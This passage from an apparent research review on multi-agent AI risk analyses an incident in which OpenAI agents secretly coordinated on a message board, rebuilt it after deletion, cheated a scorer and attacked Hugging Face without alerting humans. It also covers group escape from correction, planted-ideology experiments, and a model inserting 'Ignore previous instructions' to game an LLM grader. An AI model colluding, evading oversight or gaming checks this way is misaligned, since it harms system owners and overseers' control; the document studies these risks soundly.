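The agents on the board may have been misbehaving before they found it. Anderson argues that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. This would help explain why over 90% of the 533 agents active during the main phase joined the attack, and why none tried to alert a human. It can't be the whole explanation, since the agent that went ahead after reading "GO" had first decided to hold back. A few agents resisted the group's influence by refusing to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. To measure that influence, we would need to compare these agents with agents that had the same tasks but no message board, which neither investigation did.

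OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents, and it believes that the unauthorised contact began as a generalisation from this training. According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that the training played an important part in making the agents defer to one another. The deference could still be a group effect, with this training as its source. Developers can alter a habit that comes from one kind of training, but they will have more trouble if capable agents keep discovering for themselves that joining forces helps them. Anderson mentions a possible sign of such independent discovery. The UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated across separate test runs, though Anthropic probably uses similar training.

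On either account, the individual agents were not harmless. They broke their own instructions, so the incident also fails to meet the definition of emergence by Altmann and colleagues, which requires every agent to meet its local specification. Another of Anderson's cases is closer to harmless agents causing harm together. In 2025 a hacking group known as GTG-1002 split an espionage campaign into innocent-looking subtasks, which separate Claude agents carried out, but the human hackers supplied the goal. The OpenAI incident is therefore good evidence that groups can gain capabilities, but there is still no clear case of harmless agents forming a harmful goal.

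### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

In theory, a group can escape human control even if every member would accept correction when acting alone. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (AAMAS 2026), Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond proved this for agents that can act immediately, wait for a human's approval, or switch themselves off. They call an agent corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

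An agent that doesn't know whether its action would do good benefits from waiting, because the human can block the action if it is harmful. But the human sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the value of acting follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how error-prone the human is. A lone agent is then corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, meaning that it defers if it is unsure enough and the human is reliable enough.

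When two agents with the same human overseer choose at the same time, the group counts as corrigible if both waiting is an equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which an agent would rather not wait. The definition considers only equilibria in which agents don't randomise. If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is individually corrigible. This is because the other agent's contribution adds the same amount to all of an agent's options, so it can't change which is best. Without this additivity, the guarantee can fail.

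In the paper's example, agents A and B each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4*u*<sub>A</sub> + 0.6*u*<sub>B</sub>. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = β = 1. The limit for a lone agent is 0.5, so each would wait if the other were off. Together they face these expected payoffs, with A's first:

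| | B acts | B waits | B off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| A waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| A off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, A can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign. If A waits, the manager might run only B's campaign, which A expects to lose money. Once A has launched, B can raise its own expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Both agents launching is the only equilibrium, although each expects a lower payoff than if both waited.

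The example doesn't depend on 0.48 being close to the limit of 0.5. When A acts, B's action adds 0.6*u*<sub>B</sub> − 0.6*u*<sub>A</sub>. If each agent expects μ from its own campaign and −μ from the other's, this difference has mean 1.2μ and variance 0.72 for B. The one-agent condition, applied to the difference, implies that B refuses to wait once μ exceeds 0.3. The same calculation for A gives a threshold of 0.2, so both acting is an equilibrium for any μ above 0.3.

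An earlier version of the paper includes an example in which the danger is mistrust between two nations' cyber-defence systems. Agrawal and colleagues give each system a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, so each system will wait only if it expects the other to wait.

Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many ways of combining the agents' values besides the one in the advertising example. Their model assumes that beliefs are fixed, agents can't communicate, and an agent can override the off switch. The model doesn't describe the OpenAI incident, where agents communicated constantly and joined a collective project instead of racing to act before a human could choose. The theorem is better evidence for Anderson's wider lesson that testing each agent separately can't establish that a group is safe.

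### How much a group adds

Anthropic compared cooperating and independent agents in a search for security flaws. It gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine. They found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Agents working separately found 21 flaws in 6.5 million tokens, so the group found about three times as many per token. But the separate agents were told to focus on the projects' core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token.

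This suggests that much of the group's apparent advantage came from its larger budget and its freedom to choose where to look. Cooperation may still have helped the agents make that choice, since they built tools and specialised, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Anderson adds that cooperation can do little to help in a search for separate flaws, because one agent can find each flaw alone. A real attack may depend on combining several agents' discoveries, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

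Experiments on the spread of bad ideas are also partly reassuring. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one agent with a planted ideology into a team of six coding agents and let it message the others. They refined that agent's instructions over successive rounds to help the ideology spread. Harmful ideas, such as the supremacy of AI over humans, spread less well than benign ones, such as devotion to whales. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy completely, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

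*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether models with deliberately misaligned instructions carry their goals into later sessions. Pooled across ten models, 58% of runs ended in misaligned action, with rates from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the instructions gave the model only bad values and no explicit goal, the pooled rate was 18%. These results are less encouraging than those of Papadopoulos and colleagues but don't contradict them, because that study tested whether agents that had no bad goals to begin with would adopt a bad idea.

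The OpenAI agents were an intermediate case. Nobody had given them malicious instructions, but the ideas on the board, unlike a devotion to whales, offered help with a task they were trying hard to finish. The agents also lacked ordinary protections. OpenAI later found in tests that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That fits the finding that simple defences work, provided developers apply them to internal tests too.

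Anderson expects the problem to grow because agents with ambitious goals have the most reason to recruit others. He also expects the groups that survive attempts to remove them to tend to be the most persistent. The incident supports only part of this argument. The agents sought help when they were stuck and rebuilt their board after OpenAI erased it, but they were only trying to pass a test.

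## What classic agent research and frontier-AI risk work miss in each other

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face devised mailboxes, vetoes and signed messages on their own. Researchers on multi-agent systems have studied message formats, voting and trust between programs for decades, and many of them complain that the people who build LLM agents ignore this work. But much of this work depends on conditions that LLM agents don't meet.

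### The complaint

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They accept that LLM agents are reactive, meaning they respond to events, and proactive, meaning they start on subtasks unprompted. But classic researchers also expect an intelligent agent to be social, which means working out what other agents want, negotiating with them and enlisting their help. LLMs mostly learn to answer a user's requests in isolation, and developers then script their social roles in a prompt. Some so-called multi-agent systems might work just as well if built as ensembles, in which independent components each produce an answer and a simple rule combines them.

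Classic researchers also try to describe an environment without assuming much about the agents in it, so that a robot, a person and a simple program could all take part. La Malfa and colleagues classified about 100 papers that test groups of LLM agents and found that the vast majority represented the environment as text, which suits only language models. Relying on free text can also cause problems for language models themselves. In Camel, a system in which two LLMs instruct each other, the developers noticed that the agents sometimes swapped roles or got stuck exchanging messages endlessly.

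Agents are asynchronous if they act in their own time instead of waiting for a turn. If one agent sends data to another at irregular intervals, a new batch may arrive before the receiver has finished the last one. The receiver must then either store the new batch or ask the sender to wait. Most developers of LLM systems avoid such problems by running the agents in a fixed sequence or side by side. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous agents. For comparison, they mention an outside list of more than 1,400 papers on LLM agents, but it only indicates the size of the field, so 22 in 1,400 isn't a measured share.

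La Malfa and colleagues' last complaint is that, of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, only a few define a clear way to measure it. Most just describe the most striking episodes. They suggest starting from the agents' objective. If agents told to maximise productivity find a way to cheat on the measure of productivity, their behaviour still relates to that objective. If they start pursuing something else, that is a different kind of emergence. Most of the OpenAI agents showed only the first kind, since they were trying to get past the scorer. The few that put the group ahead of their own task came closer to the second.

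Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, compare today's systems with ten concepts from AAMAS research. They rate negotiation and trust as absent, and communication as improvised. They propose putting a conventional agent in charge and using LLMs only for specific parts of the work. A conventional agent stops and prompts its user when it can't determine what to do, whereas an LLM nearly always does something. Other agents may then build on a bad action for many steps before anyone notices, and someone has to find and undo all of it. Dignum and Dignum also partly blame their own community, which they admit "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

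Michael Wooldridge, a co-author of the La Malfa paper, was more welcoming towards LLMs in an AAMAS 2026 keynote, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*. In the abstract, Wooldridge (2026) credits them with giving "new life to our old dream" of teams of expert programs. Wooldridge's example is Google DeepMind's co-Scientist, which has exactly the structure that researchers envisaged decades ago. Wooldridge also asks what lessons three decades of research hold for LLM agents, but leaves the answer for the talk.

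Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) make the harshest and most recent criticism. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, part of a larger AAMAS community report, they blame recent security incidents partly on LLM researchers' failure to consult the agent literature. Their example is the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't say which classic method would have prevented it. The best candidate among those they review is adjustable autonomy, which gives an agent explicit rules for when to act, ask, wait or hand control back to a person. Such rules might have led the OpenAI agents to alert a human when they got stuck. But they help only if the agent follows them, and these agents were already breaking their instructions. Other classic tools, such as methods for sharing plans and tracking commitments, might even have made the attack more efficient.

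### How much of the complaint still holds

La Malfa and colleagues consider the objection that agents don't need social skills if a central program, or orchestrator, hands out the tasks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks or guidance for this approach. The objection is strong when one company owns all the agents and can give them the same goal, but much weaker when the agents work for rivals, because neither side has reason to accept the other's orchestrator. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) experimented with agents acting for different principals. Even honest, competent agents often failed to reach satisfactory outcomes with current tools, and faulty or malicious ones could stall progress completely.

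Another reply is that ordinary language works well enough. The number of tokens it uses is a problem in large groups, but researchers have found ways to reduce it. One method cut it by 28–73%, although the method needs expensive training that doesn't transfer to new tasks. Biologists learn a lot about emergence in flocks and ant colonies by watching them, and AI researchers could reasonably discover emergent behaviours the same way. But they need a measure to tell whether a behaviour is becoming more common from one generation of models to the next.

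Other parts of the complaint are now out of date. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents. The agents on the message board worked at their own pace, as did Anthropic's swarms. Anthropic's agents have also negotiated truces, and the OpenAI agents signed their messages, so negotiation and trust are no longer absent. But the agents improvised these solutions, and nobody can guarantee they will do so again.

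The two communities seem to disagree most about training. La Malfa and colleagues want developers to train models from the start to cooperate, compete and influence one another. Hammond and colleagues suggest that development standards might have to caution against multi-agent training if it makes some risks worse, especially in settings that reward strategic behaviour and deception. The July incident, which OpenAI traces partly to training in delegation, supports their caution, because an agent that is good at enlisting others can also enlist them to cheat.

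### Does the complaint apply to the 2025 report?

These critics object to research on LLM agents in general, and neither La Malfa and colleagues nor Mirsky and colleagues cite Hammond and colleagues. The two camps overlap. Hammond has published with Wooldridge, a co-author of the La Malfa paper, and when the 2025 report calls for new communication protocols, it cites work led by Samuele Marro, another co-author of that paper.

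Still, few of the works Hammond and colleagues cite are from AAMAS. Of the first 410 entries in their alphabetical reference list, which run from A to early L, seven are AAMAS papers and one is from the associated journal, about 2% in total. This share understates how much they draw on classic agent research, because much of it, including Stone and colleagues' challenge, appeared elsewhere. The list covers game theory and learning well but omits the 1994 paper on KQML, an early standard language for messages between agents. The complaint of neglect therefore applies more to the report's treatment of communication languages than to its treatment of games.

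Direct criticism of the report is hard to find, and there may be none on arXiv. Other researchers have mostly used the report, perhaps because they agree with it or because there is little to refute in a list of things that could go wrong.

### What classic results take for granted

Researchers in classic agent research also admit that their methods have limits. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a guarantee proved for one model of the world may fail when an agent misreads language, lacks relevant information or uses a tool with unexpected effects.

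Many classic results also assume more control or knowledge than anyone is likely to have. Social laws need an authority that can bind every agent. The safe Pareto improvement in the desert example requires both countries to know what each outcome is worth. The sequential social dilemmas are small video games, and LOLA assumes that the other agent learns in a particular way. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that when rival companies build agents independently, a fix is unlikely to help if it requires all the agents to use the same learning algorithm or someone to change the agents' objectives. They add that, until recently, most work on multi-agent systems dealt with pure cooperation or pure competition rather than mixed motives.

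*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists letting agents pay each other to cooperate, and opponent shaping, among the most promising methods for mixed motives. When it was published, these methods were still limited to fairly simple learning agents, not LLM agents. Later in 2025, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* took a first step by applying opponent shaping to LLM agents in simple games.

Some classic research requires much less control over the agents or knowledge of them. Ad hoc teamwork requires control over only one agent. Mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested agents to a good result, doesn't require the designer to know the agents' private costs. In an example from Dignum and Dignum, trucks bid to deliver packages, and each package goes to the truck that can deliver it most cheaply.

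Suppose delivering a package would cost truck A 40, truck B 50 and truck C 70. The lowest bidder wins, and the auctioneer pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, A wins, receives 50 and makes a profit of 10. A can't gain by lying, because its bid affects only whether it wins, not how much it receives for winning. The same is true of B and C, so the auctioneer can find the cheapest truck without knowing anyone's costs in advance.

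But this result assumes that the trucks don't make side deals. If A persuades B to stay out, the second-lowest bid is 70 and A's profit rises to 30. A can pay B 10 and still double its original profit. Agents colluded readily in Anthropic's pricing game, so this assumption may well fail for LLM agents. Designers can try to make side deals harder, but then the simple proof is no longer enough to show that the trucks will bid honestly.

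### Formal messages between agents

Classic agent researchers often recommend formal communication languages, so these are a good test of which of their ideas apply to frontier AI. In ordinary speech, "a car is coming" can be information, a warning or an order to get off the road. KQML and a later standard, FIPA-ACL, reduce this ambiguity by giving every message a type, such as inform, query or request.

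Dignum and Dignum illustrate the benefit of a formal language with an example in which you want to avoid a visitor. Your assistant asks the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. You want the host's assistant to answer only if it can look up the time, not to contact the visitor and explain that you were asking. A formal language has separate message types for asking what another assistant already knows and for requesting that it find out, so your assistant can send the first.

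Part of this carries over easily to LLMs. An LLM can fill in a form with a message type and content, and ordinary software can log the message or reject it if the type is missing. The software can also enforce the type, for example by letting a query trigger a calendar search but not an email. This works even if the model doesn't understand the difference between types.

Choosing the message type is harder. If you tell your assistant to "find out when she's coming", it has to guess which type you want. If it wrongly chooses a request, the message will still be valid. A conventional program could make you choose from a menu, but then you would lose much of the convenience of talking to an LLM.

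The answer may also be false. FIPA-ACL allows agent *i* to inform agent *j* of a proposition *p* only if *i* believes *p* and doesn't believe that *j* already has a view on it. If a program keeps its beliefs in a database, its designer can check whether it believes *p*. Nobody can check this reliably for an LLM, which may put an invented arrival time into a correctly formatted inform message.

Classic researchers knew of a similar problem. In 1998 Munindar Singh, who also worked on the paper by Mirsky and colleagues, argued that outsiders can't check the private beliefs of an agent that someone else built, and proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. This suits LLM agents better than a definition based on beliefs. If the host's assistant commits to an arrival time of three o'clock, a log and a clock are enough to show whether it was right, though only after the event.

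Finally, the receiver must not treat information as an order. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which an LLM did. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on texts mentioning that phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" can manipulate LLMs, then had it write film reviews, which a second LLM scored from 0 to 10 for positivity. About 4% of the time, the model put such an instruction in its review and the second LLM awarded 1,000 points. The model never tried this when told that a human would do the scoring. Labelling the review "inform" might not have helped, because the label and the review both reach the scorer as text. Ordinary code that rejects scores above 10 would have stopped this particular trick.

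Even perfect messages would not change the agents' incentives. Sellers could still fix prices in correctly labelled messages, and the OpenAI agents built their own channel without permission. Formal languages therefore help most with preventing misunderstandings between honest agents and with working out afterwards who promised what. Chugh and colleagues propose a modern version, a "social harness" that manages an agent's dealings with other agents. It would prevent some communication failures, help agents detect invalid messages, and support investigations and penalties when something goes wrong.

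Norms are harder to carry over, because a good norm has exceptions. Dignum and Dignum point out that everyone accepts speeding when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital. Treating norms as fixed constraints would miss such exceptions. Dignum and Dignum doubt that LLMs can learn them from data, because violations are rare and varied and most of the data comes from Western societies. But agents that find exceptions too readily are also dangerous, like the OpenAI agent that joined the attack despite its doubts. For actions that harmful, a fixed constraint enforced by ordinary software seems safer than an agent's judgement about when a norm applies.

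### From mechanisms to risks

Hammond and colleagues set out to identify the mechanisms behind potential harms, not to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, as a risk analysis normally would. They acknowledge that those estimates will require new methods. Researchers also still have to work out the specific chains of events through which many of the harms could arise.

Without estimates of probability and damage, it is hard to decide which risks to tackle first. Suppose, as an invented example, that price-fixing by agents has a 10% chance each year of costing $1 million, an expected loss of $100,000. A cascade of failures across a financial network would cost $1 billion, but its yearly chance could be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.1%. Its expected loss is then between $10,000 and $1 million, so it could be a tenth as important as the price-fixing or ten times as important. A convincing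 description of how a cascade might start doesn't narrow that range.

Tests could narrow the range, but Hammond and colleagues note that developers may have to test their agents together, which is difficult if they want to keep commercial secrets. A test also has to resemble real use. The driving experiment, for instance, provides almost no evidence of how often real cars would block an ambulance.

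A list of mechanisms is still useful for choosing safeguards. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between LLM agents in simulated markets, uses the classification this way. If agents hold private information, a public log can reduce the imbalance. If they can't make believable promises, explicit, auditable steps for escalating a dispute may help. Choosing these safeguards doesn't require knowing how likely the problem is, but deciding how much to spend on them does.

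*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by Reid and others at the Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit, offers a more practical method. It covers only systems in which an organisation controls its own agents, and focuses on six ways such systems can fail, including errors that cascade from agent to agent and groups that conform to a wrong answer. It advises organisations to begin with simulations and move towards real use in stages, so that they gather evidence before a failure can do much harm. This method doesn't provide general probabilities either, but an organisation can use it to gather evidence about its own system.

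The method makes the classic assumption that a designer is in control, which is more realistic inside a company than in an open market. But even a company that controls its agents may not know what they are doing, as OpenAI discovered with its agents' first message board.
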